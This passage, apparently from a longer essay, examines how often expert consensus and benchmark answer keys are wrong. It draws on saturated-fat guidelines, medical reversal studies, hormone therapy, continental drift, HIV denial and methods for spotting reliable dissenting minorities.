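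Sceptics point out that the 17% reduction is in a combined count of different events. *Foods to Prevent Cardiometabolic Disease* notes that the 2015 edition of the Cochrane review also found a 17% reduction in combined events, but no significant effect on deaths or on any of the other outcomes it examined. Combining outcomes makes a real effect easier to detect because there are more events to count, but it also makes it harder to tell which events the diet prevents.

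Steen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Interventions Aimed at Reducing or Modifying Saturated Fat Intake*, reviewed 17 trials with 66,337 adults and separated people by their risk of heart disease. Among people at high risk, they found evidence of low to moderate certainty that cutting or replacing saturated fat reduces deaths, heart attacks and strokes over five years. People at low risk showed no clear benefit in that time (HealthDay, 2025). Eleven of the trials replaced saturated fat mainly with polyunsaturated fat and only four with carbohydrate, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Reducing Saturated Fat May Reduce Mortality, NFMI, Stroke in High-Risk Individuals* (2026).

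The result for low-risk people is hard to interpret. Few of them have a heart attack within five years, so a real benefit would be difficult to detect, and cholesterol does its damage over decades. One expert who commented on the review for the Science Media Centre maintained that eating less saturated fat helps the whole population. This may well be right, but it is an inference from cholesterol and cohort studies, since the trials haven't run long enough to test it.

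Much of the remaining disagreement is about a few old trials. Cardiologists often say that replacing saturated fat with vegetable oil cuts cardiovascular disease by about 30%, roughly as much as cholesterol-lowering statins do. *What cardiologists want you to know about MAHA's push* (LaMotte, 2026) repeats the figure. In 2017, the Heart Association derived it from four trials, including one in Oslo and one in two Finnish mental hospitals.

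*The Scientific Foundation* rejects both the Finnish and Oslo trials. It argues that the Finnish trial wasn't properly randomised. In Oslo, the comparison group got about a quarter of its calories from hydrogenated margarines. The treatment group cut these out and also received sardines in cod liver oil, which supplied about 40 times the average American intake of the omega-3 fats found in fish. The treatment group's better results therefore can't be credited to vegetable oil alone. After excluding trials like this, the paper finds no benefit.

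They do count a trial in Sydney, in which men who replaced saturated fat with safflower oil died at a higher rate. Earlier reviews missed its full results, which went unpublished for decades. But the Heart Association had excluded the trial because the treatment group ate a margarine that contained trans fat. Both sides have good reasons for their exclusions, and both sets of reasons involve trans fat. With so few trials, leaving out one or two is enough to change the conclusion.

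The reviewers were moderately certain that replacing saturated fat with these oils doesn't reduce deaths, but they rated their certainty about coronary heart disease "very low". The very low rating is a reason to say that nobody knows whether the oils help with heart disease, which is a weaker claim than saying that they don't.

### The guidelines of January 2026

The *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030* (2026) keep the old limit on saturated fat of 10% of calories, although the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said "We are ending the war on saturated fats" when he released them on 7 January 2026, as Undark reports. They also recommend full-fat dairy, count meat among the sources of healthy fats, and allow butter or beef tallow as alternatives to oils such as olive oil.

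This advice is hard to follow all at once. For someone who eats 2,000 calories a day, the 10% limit is about 22 grams of saturated fat. If the three recommended servings of dairy are cups of whole milk, they supply 13 or 14 grams, and a tablespoon of butter adds another 7. That leaves a gram or two for meat, eggs and everything else. Stanford Medicine's *2025–2030 Dietary Guidelines* makes the same objection, although many nutritionists were relieved that the limit was kept.

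The advisory committee of 20 scientists had spent 22 months on its report. It recommended keeping saturated fat below 10% of calories by replacing it with unsaturated fat, mainly from plants. The departments published a table showing that they adopted 14 of the committee's 56 recommendations, adopted another 12 in part and rejected 30. Many of those rejected concerned matters such as the names of food groups, but they also included the advice to replace butter with vegetable oil and to choose low-fat dairy.

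Their main complaint was that the committee examined every question through a "health equity lens", meaning it considered race, culture and income. That may be a fair criticism of the committee's framing, but it doesn't show that any of its findings about fat were wrong.

The departments commissioned new reviews from nine other specialists, and the National Institutes of Health arranged peer review. Four of the nine disclosed fees, funding or grants from beef, pork or dairy organisations. A commission on which Kennedy and Rollins sit had earlier questioned the advisory committee's own financial interests. Health groups replied in CSPI's *Kennedy, Rollins urged to uphold DGAC recommendations* that the committee's process was designed to minimise bias. The American Society for Nutrition supports the emphasis on minimally processed food but warns in *ASN seeks transparency on the scientific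 process behind the new Dietary Guidelines* that abandoning the established process undermines trust in the guidelines.

The departments' standard of evidence is a better defence than their complaint about equity. They want strong evidence, ideally from trials, before recommending a highly processed food over a minimally processed one, and they class refined oils as highly processed. If the evidence is weak, they favour the minimally processed food.

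The committee also had a default. Its review of saturated fat, which the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) summarises online, found limited evidence that switching adults from higher-fat to lower-fat dairy makes no difference to cardiovascular disease. The committee still kept the advice to drink low-fat milk, because it didn't think the evidence was strong enough to justify a change. Both groups had little evidence about milk, and they gave opposite advice because they disagreed about what to recommend when the evidence is weak.

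Both sides of the public argument have been more confident than the trials justify. Kim Williams, a past president of the American College of Cardiology, told LaMotte that promoting saturated fat "goes against all nutrition and cardiology science". Marty Makary, the head of the Food and Drug Administration, accused earlier officials of "demonizing" natural, healthy fats. The trials give more support to Williams on what to do for people at high risk. Carol Kirkpatrick, a nutrition researcher interviewed by Halpern (2026) in *What the 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines Mean for Heart Health*, was calmer, noting that many of the core messages had carried over from earlier editions and that the emphasis had shifted.

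### Three answer keys for one question

Official guidance usually matches expert consensus, but the government officials who decide it also have to consider what schools can serve and what the public will follow, and they may have political promises to keep. Official US advice changed from choosing low-fat milk on 6 January 2026 to including full-fat dairy on 7 January. An answer key copied from the government website would have changed too, even though specialists hadn't changed their minds overnight.

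A committee's report is a better guide to consensus, but it isn't the consensus itself. The government chose the 20 members, who reached agreement through discussion, and the nine reviewers who disagreed with them were also qualified. The objections from cardiologists and nutritionists suggest that most specialists side with the committee on saturated fat, but only a survey could show how large the majority is.

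Someone compiling a test in 2026 could therefore take the answers from official guidance, the committee's report or the trials. The table shows the answer from each source to a vague question and to a more precise one. The official answer to the more precise question comes from the departments' supporting report, because the guidelines don't cover it.

| Question | Official guidance | Advisory committee | Randomised trials |
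|---|---|---|---|
| Is fat bad for you? | No, but limit saturated fat | Saturated fat is, so replace it with unsaturated fat | Cutting total fat made no clear difference to heart disease |
| Does replacing butter with vegetable oil lower an adult's risk of heart disease? | Not shown | Possibly, on limited evidence | Replacing saturated fat may help people at high risk; no clear benefit for others within five years |

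The first question is a bad one because the three answers are about different things and don't contradict each other. A system that replied "it depends which fat" would be right, but it would get no credit under a yes-or-no answer key.

The second question is much better, but the answers still differ, and this time the disagreement is real. If the test allowed only yes or no, a compiler who followed the committee would probably write "yes" and one who followed the departments would write "no". The trials would support "yes" only for some adults. The most accurate entry would be "not established for adults in general", but few test formats have room for it.

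If the question were instead whether replacing butter with unsaturated oils lowers LDL cholesterol, all three sources would support the answer yes. The committee graded the evidence for this as strong, based on 12 randomised trials, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *Unsaturated vs saturated fats, Dietary Guidelines on dairy, meat & plant-based oils* (2024). The departments' reviewers accept that cholesterol fell in the old trials.

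The answer key would be reliable for the cholesterol question. But most people would rather know whether changing their diet will prevent a heart attack, and experts don't agree on the answer to that.

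## How often does expert consensus turn out to be wrong?

The ulcer and dietary fat cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often experts are wrong. Several groups of researchers have estimated that rate in medicine by counting cases, since trials and written guidelines leave a record to search. Their estimates range from 0.3% to 40%, and much of the difference comes from what they counted as a change and which total they divided by.

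### Reversals in trials

Doctors often replace a good treatment with a better one without having been wrong about the old one. Cifu and Prasad (2015), in *Medical Debates and Medical Reversal*, use "reversal" only for an accepted practice that turns out to be inferior to a simpler or older one, or to doing nothing. The studies that count reversals also include practices that turn out to be no better than these alternatives.

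*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) examined 7,036 articles published between 2003 and 2017. Of these, 3,017 reported randomised trials of a medical practice, and in 415 of those, a practice already in use did no better than the alternative. The team then looked for systematic reviews of the same practices and dropped 19 cases that a review contradicted, which left 396 reversals.

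The 396 reversals amount to 24% of the 1,644 trials that tested established practice. They are 13% of all 3,017 trials, but that total includes 1,373 trials of new treatments, and the failure of a new treatment doesn't show that an accepted practice was wrong. A sceptic might count only the 209 reversals that a systematic review confirmed, which lowers the rate for established practice to 13%. For the other 187, the reviews were inconclusive or didn't exist.

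*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013), an earlier count, gives the highest figure. It found 363 articles in ten years of a single journal that tested an established practice. The practice failed in 146 of them (40%) and held up in 138 (38%), and the rest were inconclusive.

Established practice appears to be overturned less often in cancer medicine. In *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021) found 64 reversals, which is 13% of the 495 trials that tested established practice and 4% of all 1,542 trials they examined. Because two-thirds of all the trials tested something new, the 4% can't support their inference that most cancer practices in use have evidence behind them. At least half of the reversed practices had been in use for nine years or more.

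### Survival in guidelines and reviews

Another approach starts with a list of expert recommendations and checks how many are still accepted later. This is closer to what someone writing an answer key needs, because a guideline is a dated list of accepted answers.

*Durability of Class I American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association Clinical Practice* (Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues, 2014) compared 11 cardiology guidelines with their next editions. It covered only the strongest class of recommendation, for treatments that doctors should give. Of 619 such recommendations, the next editions kept 80%, weakened 8.9% and reversed 0.3% (two, according to Medical News Today). The rest had no counterpart in the next edition.

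Clinical guidelines were more likely to keep a recommendation in their next edition if it had stronger evidence. They kept 90.5% of recommendations based on several randomised trials, 81.0% of those based on one trial or on observational studies, and 73.7% of those based on opinion, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Durability of Class I ACC AHA Clinical Practice Guideline* (2014). NEJM Journal Watch reports that guideline writers later weakened or reversed 3.8% of even the recommendations based on several trials.

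Outright reversals are also rare in guidelines on digestive diseases. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Gholami, Khan and colleagues, 2021) compared successive editions of 129 guidelines published between 1990 and 2019 and found 11 reversals. Each guideline contains many recommendations, so the rate per recommendation must be much lower than 11 in 129.

Cochrane reviews offer a third kind of list, because their authors are supposed to search for new studies every few years and revise the conclusion if necessary. In *Investing in updating*, French, McDonald and colleagues (2005) re-examined in 2002 the reviews that were complete in 1998. Of the 254 that had been updated, 23 (9%) had a substantially different conclusion. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed reviews from 2010 until 2017 and found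 that the conclusion changed in 8 (4%) of the 204 updates that pooled results for a main outcome. Authors may be quicker to update a review when they know a new study threatens its conclusion, which would make both rates too high.

These rates also cover only a few years. If 9% of conclusions changed every four years, nearly 40% would change within twenty years, although the pace probably slows as evidence accumulates.

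| Source | Numerator and denominator | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Reversals, among articles testing established practice | 146 of 363 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Reversals, among trials of established practice | 396 of 1,644 | 24% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Reversals, among all trials of a medical practice | 396 of 3,017 | 13% |
| Haslam and colleagues | Reversals, among cancer trials of established practice | 64 of 495 | 13% |
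| French and colleagues | Changed conclusions, among updated Cochrane reviews | 23 of 254 | 9% |
| Neuman and colleagues | Weakened or reversed, among strong cardiology recommendations | 57 of 619 | 9% |
| Neuman and colleagues | Reversed outright, among the same recommendations | 2 of 619 | 0.3% |

### Two biases that pull in opposite directions

Researchers seldom run trials of practices that nobody doubts. No ethics committee would let them withhold insulin from half of a group of people with type 1 diabetes, for example, so insulin is never counted in the reversal rate. The practices that are counted are more doubtful than average, which pushes the rate up. Gholami and colleagues make the same point about the 40% figure, which applies only to practices that somebody chose to test rigorously.

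A loose definition of "established" pushes the rate up further. Peer reviewers of the 2019 study asked whether some of the reversed practices had ever been in wide use, and Herrera-Perez and colleagues replied that this was a fair point. They had counted any practice that appeared in guidelines or that they could show was used outside trials, even occasionally. Their reversals include giving vitamin A to newborns in poor countries, which the World Health Organization had said there wasn't enough evidence to recommend, and using wearable activity trackers to lose weight. Someone writing a careful answer key before those trials might not have endorsed either practice.

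The opposite bias may be larger. A practice can't be reversed until someone tests it, however useless it is. By 2007, half of US operating rooms used a brain monitor intended to detect patients who were awake under anaesthesia. A large randomised trial found it no better than standard monitoring, but not until 2008.

Much of medicine is still where that monitor was in 2007. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* covers 76 heart guidelines from 2013 to 2024. Expert opinion was the only support for 46% of their recommendations, and just 14% had the highest grade of evidence. Drug companies have little reason to fund a trial that might discredit a product they already sell. Haslam and colleagues note that companies helped fund 78% of cancer trials in general but only 41% of those that produced a reversal. Even after a trial contradicts their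 recommendations, specialist societies can be slow to drop them.

Some arithmetic shows how much the untested practices matter. Suppose doctors accept 1,000 practices, researchers test 100 of them, and 24 fail. If all 900 untested practices work, the true failure rate is 2.4%. If they fail as often as the tested ones, it is 24%. If none of them work, it is 92.4%. In general, the failure rate is

*qr* + (1 − *q*)*u*

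where *q* is the share of practices that researchers have tested, *r* is the failure rate among those, and *u* is the failure rate among the rest. The trial counts estimate *r*, but nobody has measured *u*, and it matters most when *q* is small. It is probably lower than *r*, because researchers pick doubtful practices to test, but it can hardly be zero when so many recommendations are based on opinion. With *u* at 10%, the total in this example comes to about 11%.

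### Useless, false or not yet known

A reversal doesn't always mean that an answer key would have been wrong. It depends on what the key claimed.

Some recommended practices turn out not to work. National guidelines recommended compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore thigh-length stockings got a clot in a deep vein, compared with 10.5% of those who didn't, and the stockings caused more side effects. The claim that stockings prevent clots in these patients would have been a false answer key entry, or at least a badly exaggerated one.

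Other reversals concern only a comparison. Surgeons often repaired torn knee cartilage in people who also had arthritis, until a trial found that after six months the patients assigned to physical therapy were doing about as well. This result removed support for the claim that surgery works better than physical therapy, but not for the claim that patients improve after surgery.

A failed trial may also leave the question open. Herrera-Perez and colleagues count a trial of yearly mammograms for women in their forties as a reversal. The women offered screening had 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer, but the data were compatible with anything from 34% fewer to 4% more, so the correct entry in the answer key changed from "yes" to "not shown".

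Cochrane conclusions often move from "not enough evidence" to an answer. French and colleagues had 119 reviews with new studies and comparable figures. The main result became statistically significant in six of them, meaning that chance was no longer a likely explanation, and stopped being significant in five. Other conclusions changed because the review authors had changed the question, and one changed because a second trial made its authors more certain of what they already thought. An entry of "not enough evidence" in 1998 was correct when its author wrote it. It becomes an error in the answer key only if the format forces a choice between yes and no. This complicates any test built from changed verdicts, such as MedChangeQA.

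### Hormone therapy, revised more than once

Menopausal hormone therapy has undergone all of these kinds of change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the oestrogen pill Premarin for hot flushes in 1942, according to Shaw Local's *FDA removes menopause hormone therapy warning after 20 years* (2026). In the 1970s, studies linked oestrogen taken alone to cancer of the womb lining. Doctors added a second hormone, a progestogen, to counter this risk, and prescriptions recovered. By the 1990s, millions of American women were taking hormones, believing that the drugs also prevented heart disease and dementia, according to Castanet's *FDA will remove long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs*.

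That belief came largely from observational studies, in which the women who took hormones also tended to be healthier and better off. The Women's Health Initiative then tested hormones in randomised trials with more than 26,000 women. It stopped one trial early, in 2002, because women on hormones had more breast cancer, heart disease, strokes and blood clots. In 2003 the FDA added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind. Prescriptions fell steeply among women of all ages.

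About two-thirds of the women in the trials were 60 or older, whereas most women who want treatment for hot flushes are around 50. Later analyses suggested that the risks are low for women who start before 60 or within ten years of menopause. Guidelines came to recommend hormones for a limited time to younger women with symptoms and no complicating risks. In November 2025 the FDA announced it would remove the boxed warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia. It approved the first six new labels in February 2026 and three more in October, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026).

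In this case the FDA was catching up with specialists, since the new prescribing information mostly matches what guidelines already recommended. The change was also smaller than headlines suggested, because warnings about heart disease and breast cancer remain elsewhere on the labels, and oestrogen-only products that act on the whole body keep their boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining. Critics said the FDA should have asked its independent advisers to consider the change in public.

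The old claim that hormones prevent disease has also returned in a new form. Makary, who heads the FDA, cites figures suggesting that hormones may reduce heart disease and Alzheimer's disease, but the researchers whose work led to the original warning dispute such broad claims. The FDA (2026) also says that randomised studies show fewer deaths among women who start within ten years of menopause. A 2015 review of hormone therapy in general found no effect on deaths, but both findings can be right because they describe different groups of women.

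An answer key from 1995 could have included the claims that hormone therapy relieves hot flushes, that oestrogen alone raises the risk of cancer of the womb lining, and that hormone therapy protects women's hearts. The first two are still right, but the third was wrong as a general claim, and specialists still argue about whether it holds for women who start treatment early. The reputation of hormone therapy has risen and fallen much more than the answers to precise questions about it have changed.

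### Beyond medicine

The rest of science has no comparable set of counts, and the best-known argument about its error rate relies on history. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that a theory's success does not show that it is roughly true or that the things it describes exist. He listed once-successful theories built around things that don't exist, such as crystalline spheres that carried the planets, phlogiston (a substance released by burning), caloric (a fluid of heat) and an ether through which light waves travelled. Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory that still seems to describe real things, there were half a dozen that don't. Philosophers often extend the argument to the present, reasoning that if most successful theories of the past were wrong, today's probably are too.

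Laudan's six-to-one ratio is a guess, which he supports with a list of failures but no count of the successes. The list also mixes ancient astronomy with nineteenth-century physics, though later scientists had far better ways of catching mistakes. And Laudan was writing about what theories say the world is made of, while few test questions are about that. When physicists gave up caloric, they had to change their answer to "What is heat?" but not to "How much heat does it take to melt a kilogram of ice?"

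Peter Vickers, another philosopher, replies in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022) that some scientific claims will never be overturned, and that outsiders can identify them without weighing the evidence themselves. He sets two main conditions. At least 95% of the relevant scientists must be willing to call the claim an established fact, and their community must be large, international and diverse. Members of such a community approach the question in different ways, and many would gain from proving the others wrong. Vickers argues that they will agree this firmly only when the evidence is overwhelming, and that scientists have never had to abandon a claim that met this standard.

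This record is less impressive than it sounds, because nobody polled scientists in 1890, when most physicists believed in the ether. Vickers could answer that the physicists of 1890 were few and mostly European, and he already considers fundamental physics unusually vulnerable to error. Both points are reasonable, but a defender could explain away many other failures this way. The standard is more useful for claims made today, because researchers can now survey scientists.

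The medical failures probably don't meet this standard. Researchers in the 1990s were unsure enough about hormones and heart disease to recruit thousands of women to study the question. Ulcers are a harder case, because a diverse panel in 1975 would have included microbiologists, few of whom had studied ulcers. It is unclear whether 95% of the panel would have called the acid theory an established fact.

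### Plausible error rates for an answer key

The ranges below are judgements based on this evidence, not measurements. They estimate the share of an answer key's entries that would be false if every entry reported the experts' view correctly. Clerical mistakes and badly worded questions would increase that share.

| Kind of claim | Plausible key-error rate | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that meet Vickers's standard, such as that red blood cells carry oxygen | Under 1% | No clear failure on record, though the record contains few surveys |
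| Effects of treatments tested in several randomised trials | 2–10% | Guideline authors weakened or reversed 3.8%, and 4–9% of updated Cochrane reviews changed their conclusion. Some of these changes weren't errors, but other errors remain undiscovered |
| Effects of treatments supported by one trial, observational studies or opinion | 10–30% | Established practices failed in 13–40% of tests, but the tested ones were more doubtful than average |
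| Causes of disease and long-term effects of diet | 5–30% | No count exists. The link between smoking and lung cancer held up, while the acid theory of ulcers did not |
| Theories about what the world is made of, in fundamental physics or a young science | 10–50% | Little better than a guess. Laudan's list shows that such theories can fail, but not how often |

Most answer keys mix several kinds of claim. A test of 100 health questions might have 60 on facts that meet Vickers's standard, 30 on well-tested treatments and 10 on treatments with weaker support. With these ranges, the key would have between two and seven false answers, roughly half of them among the last ten questions. Leaving those ten out would make the key more accurate, but it would also remove about half of the questions on which a system could be right and the experts wrong.

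## How often are dissenting minorities right, and can they be recognised in time?

When experts are wrong, a dissenter may already have the right answer. This seems more common than it is because people remember the dissenters who won, such as Galileo and the two Australians who received a Nobel Prize for tracing ulcers to a bacterium. The philosopher Boaz Miller writes in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* that "for every Galileo, there are hundreds of misguided contrarians, forgotten by history".

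"Hundreds" is a figure of speech. Nobody seems to have counted dissenting views the way researchers have counted medical reversals, and doing so would be hard because most failed dissents leave little trace. Simple arithmetic can still set an upper limit on the success rate.

### A rough count

Suppose experts agree on 100 claims, 10 of which are false, and each claim has three dissenting views that contradict both the experts and one another. All 270 dissenting views on the 90 true claims are then wrong. For each of the 10 false claims, at most one dissenting view can be right. So at most 10 of the 300 dissenting views, or 3.3%, are right.

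The share of dissenting views that are right is at most the experts' error rate divided by the number of rival views per claim. The actual share will be lower, because sometimes nobody has thought of the right answer yet.

This ceiling applies only to dissenters who propose an answer of their own. Someone who says only that the experts are wrong will be right on 10 claims in 100. Dissent on a true-or-false test is always of this second kind, so a system that disagreed with this answer key at random would be right in about 10% of its disagreements.

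To do better, an outsider needs a very reliable way to distinguish good dissents from bad ones. A feature found in 60% of correct dissents and only 5% of mistaken ones would pick out 6 of the 10 correct views, along with 14 or 15 of the 290 mistaken ones. More than two-thirds of the views selected would still be wrong.

### Continental drift

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together. Fossils of the same land plants and freshwater reptiles, and matching rock formations, are found on both sides of the Atlantic. Ancient glaciers left marks in India and southern Africa, which are now far too warm for glaciers.

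Most geologists rejected Wegener's idea of continental drift, and at a symposium in New York in 1926 most of the speakers were hostile to it. They had good objections. Wegener thought that the Earth's rotation and the tides drove the continents through the ocean floor, but the physicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also believed that Greenland was moving away from Europe by ten metres or more a year, when the true figure is about two centimetres.

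Wegener died in 1930, and his theory that continents move remained unpopular for another 30 years. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers found that magnetism preserved in old rocks made sense only if the continents had moved, and that new ocean floor was forming along ridges in the middle of the oceans. By the late 1960s most geologists accepted that continents move. The continents travel with the ocean floor as parts of large plates, rather than ploughing through it.

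A careful outsider in 1926 could have noticed that Wegener was making two claims, that the continents had moved and that certain forces had moved them. Jeffreys had refuted only the second. Geologists already accepted that there had been ice ages without agreeing on what caused them, so the lack of a cause was a poor reason to rule out movement. The usual explanation for matching fossils on separate continents was also weak, because it relied on land bridges that had sunk into the sea, and continental rock is lighter than the ocean floor and shouldn't sink. The outsider would have had no good reason to declare Wegener right, but "not established" would have been a better answer than "false" to the question of whether the continents had moved.

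### HIV denial

Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 1987 that HIV doesn't cause AIDS. He considered it a harmless virus found in people who were ill for other reasons. He attributed AIDS in America and Europe to recreational drugs and later also to AZT, the first drug used against HIV. In his view, AIDS in Africa was a new name for the effects of malnutrition and old diseases.

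He too had some reasonable objections. Researchers could find HIV in only a small fraction of the immune cells it was supposed to destroy, people often stayed well for years after infection, and nobody could explain in detail how the virus did its damage.

But his theory's predictions failed. If drugs caused AIDS, drug users without HIV should get it. Researchers in Vancouver followed a group of gay men and reported in 1993 that every case of AIDS was in a man with HIV, although many of the uninfected men used the same drugs. British researchers then looked at men with severe haemophilia, some of whom had caught HIV from contaminated blood products. The death rate stayed at 8 per 1,000 a year among the uninfected men, but had reached 81 per 1,000 among the infected by the early 1990s. From 1996, doctors combined several drugs designed to block the virus's enzymes, and AIDS deaths in the United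 States fell by nearly half within a year or so.

Duesberg didn't change his mind. In 2000 Thabo Mbeki, the president of South Africa, put him and other deniers on an advisory panel about AIDS, and the government held back HIV drugs from public hospitals, even for pregnant women. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005.

In 1987 a careful outsider could have granted that Duesberg was asking fair questions. By 2000 that outsider, even without understanding virology, could have known Duesberg was wrong, because the haemophilia figures and the fall in deaths are easy to follow.

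Judging by credentials would have misled an outsider. Wegener, who was right about continental drift, was a meteorologist writing about geology. Duesberg, who wrongly denied that HIV causes AIDS, was a member of the US National Academy of Sciences and a leading expert on retroviruses, the family to which HIV belongs. In both disputes, the side that rejected a causal claim for lack of a mechanism was wrong. Whether new kinds of evidence supported the dissenter was a better guide, but in Wegener's case that evidence took four decades to arrive.

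### Marks of a trustworthy consensus

Being shut out by the majority doesn't distinguish good dissenters from bad ones. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), describes the scientists who deny that HIV causes AIDS as marginalised and facing great difficulty in challenging the majority. That description would also have fitted Wegener's few supporters in America. Miller therefore examines the consensus instead of the dissenters, and asks what best explains why the experts agree. They may know the answer, but they may also have been lucky, share a bias, or have decided to present a united front.

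In 1956 leading geneticists signed a National Academy of Sciences report on radiation that concealed their major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and that the public couldn't cope with uncertainty. An answer key based on that report would have recorded a consensus that didn't exist.

Miller proposes three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation:

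- **Shared standards.** The experts mean the same thing by their terms and accept the same kinds of evidence. A vague statement that everyone can sign fails this test.
- **Converging evidence.** Several different kinds of evidence seem to support the claim, and the experts aren't ignoring or suppressing evidence that seems to contradict it.
- **Social diversity.** The people who agree differ in ways that could affect their judgement, such as who funds them.

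Miller argues that the third condition matters even when the evidence seems good. He imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, supported by studies of several kinds. If it emerged that tobacco companies had helped fund all of them, the evidence would look much less convincing, though none of the results had changed. Jacob Stegenga, another philosopher, thinks that stricter methods of assessing evidence could deal with this problem without requiring diversity.

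The philosopher Aviezer Tucker argued that a large and varied group is unlikely to agree by accident, because its members' biases would pull in different directions. Miriam Solomon disagrees, arguing from the history of science that experts have often reached a consensus because unrelated influences, such as ambition, ideology or a taste for simple theories, happened to favour the same view. Miller sides with her and adds a calculation. If each of 100 people is independently 95% likely to accept a claim, there is less than a 1% chance that all of them will, but about a 99% chance that at least 90 will. Near-unanimity is therefore much easier to reach by accident than unanimity. But the calculation assumes that each person is already 95% likely to agree, and doesn't show that unrelated biases would often make them so.

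Solomon argues that dissent is appropriate whenever each rival theory has some empirical success of its own, such as a correct prediction or a working technology, and that researchers should divide their efforts in proportion to those successes. In her view, a consensus is justified only when one theory has all the successes, which she thinks is rare. Her critics object that she doesn't explain how a community could divide its efforts this way, since the pressures that distort debate would also distort the division.

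Both accounts give sensible results in the two cases. In 1926 the belief in fixed continents failed Miller's second condition, because the glacial deposits seemed to contradict it. Drift explained those deposits and its rivals didn't, so on Solomon's account some geologists should have kept working on it. By the late 1990s the consensus that HIV causes AIDS met all of Miller's conditions, and Duesberg's theory had no success that the accepted one lacked.

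These tests are easy to apply well when the outcome is known, but they are harder to rely on beforehand, as the acid theory of ulcers shows. In 1975, surgery, drugs and measurements of acid secretion all seemed to support the theory, and specialists in many countries accepted it. An outsider who applied Miller's conditions that year could easily have concluded that a false claim met them. Miller uses ulcers as an example of several biases favouring one view, including drug companies' interest in selling acid-reducing medicines, but the most profitable of those drugs arrived only in the late 1970s and can't explain why specialists accepted the theory in earlier decades.

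There are also tests aimed at the dissenters. Biddle and Leuschner, whose work Miller's review covers, propose four signs that together mark a dissent as harmful:

1. Wrongly rejecting the accepted claim would have severe consequences.
2. The dissenting research breaks established standards.
3. It guards against risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
4. The two kinds of risk fall mainly on different people.

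These signs fit industry-funded doubt about climate change much better than they fit HIV denial, which did enormous harm without protecting any obvious producer. They are also signs of harm, and a reckless dissent can still turn out to be right.

### Keeping a minority view alive

Since nobody can reliably pick the right dissenter in advance, a scientific community might do better to keep several views going for a while. Zollman (2007) used a computer simulation to study how the flow of information affects this. A simple version, with two treatments for the same disease, works like this:

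1. Each scientist starts with an opinion about which treatment is better.
2. Each one uses the treatment they currently favour and records how often it succeeds.
3. Each one updates their opinion, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3.

Suppose the new treatment is slightly better than the old one, but the first few trials go badly by chance. If everyone hears about those trials, everyone may switch to the old treatment, and then nobody collects the results on the new one that would correct the mistake. If the scientists are in less contact, some never hear the bad news and keep using the new treatment. Their results eventually persuade the others.

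Zollman found that communities which share results less can be more reliable, but they take longer to agree. According to *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022), Zollman (2009) later found a similar effect from stubbornness, and other modellers have found one from mild confirmation bias and from moderate distrust between groups. Each of these keeps people testing an unpopular option for longer, but too much can stop a community from ever agreeing, as Zollman found when he combined stubbornness with poor communication.

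*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) questions how far the result holds. When one option is clearly better, almost every simulated community finds it, however well connected its members are. Restricting communication helps mainly on hard problems, where good data is scarce and withholding it wastes the most effort. Wu and O'Connor suggest that funding bodies should instead reserve some money for unpromising ideas, perhaps by lottery, which would preserve variety without withholding data from anyone.

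The model has also lost its main historical example. Palmer's 1954 study could have discouraged few researchers from pursuing the bacterial theory of ulcers, because hardly anyone was still working on it. Radomski and colleagues doubt that better examples will be easy to find. Continental drift does not fit the model's mechanism. A few geologists in the southern hemisphere kept developing the theory after most of their northern colleagues had dismissed it, but they knew the objections well and persisted because the rocks around them supported it.

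None of this undermines the simulation's logic. The simulation shows that sharing everything can make a group less reliable under certain assumptions, but not how often real scientists are in that situation. It also doesn't help someone compiling an answer key decide which view to write down today.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose a way to find a well-informed minority without knowing the correct answer or anything about the people. They ask each person to answer a question and predict how others will answer it. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

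Their best-known example is "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 65 out of 100 people say yes and expect, on average, 85% of the group to agree with them. The other 35 know about Harrisburg. They also know that it's an obscure fact, so they expect 75% of the group to say yes. The average prediction is

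0.65 × 85% + 0.35 × 75% = 81.5%

Only 65% said "yes". The other 35% said "no", more than the 18.5% people expected, so the rule correctly chooses "no".

*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) explains why this gap should point towards the truth. Suppose people know how common each opinion would be if Philadelphia were the capital and if it weren't, but not which is true. Say 80% would have the impression that it is the capital if it were, and 70% would even if it weren't. Most people therefore say yes in either case, so a majority vote can't show which is true. But their predictions of how many people will say yes have to allow for both possibilities, so they fall between 70% and 80%. If people start out thinking the two possibilities equally likely, the figures are as follows.

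| | If Philadelphia were the capital | If it were not |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 80% | 70% |
| Average prediction of how many will say yes | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Answer more popular than predicted | Yes | No |

The predictions hardly differ between the two columns, but the votes do, and the comparison gives the right answer each time.

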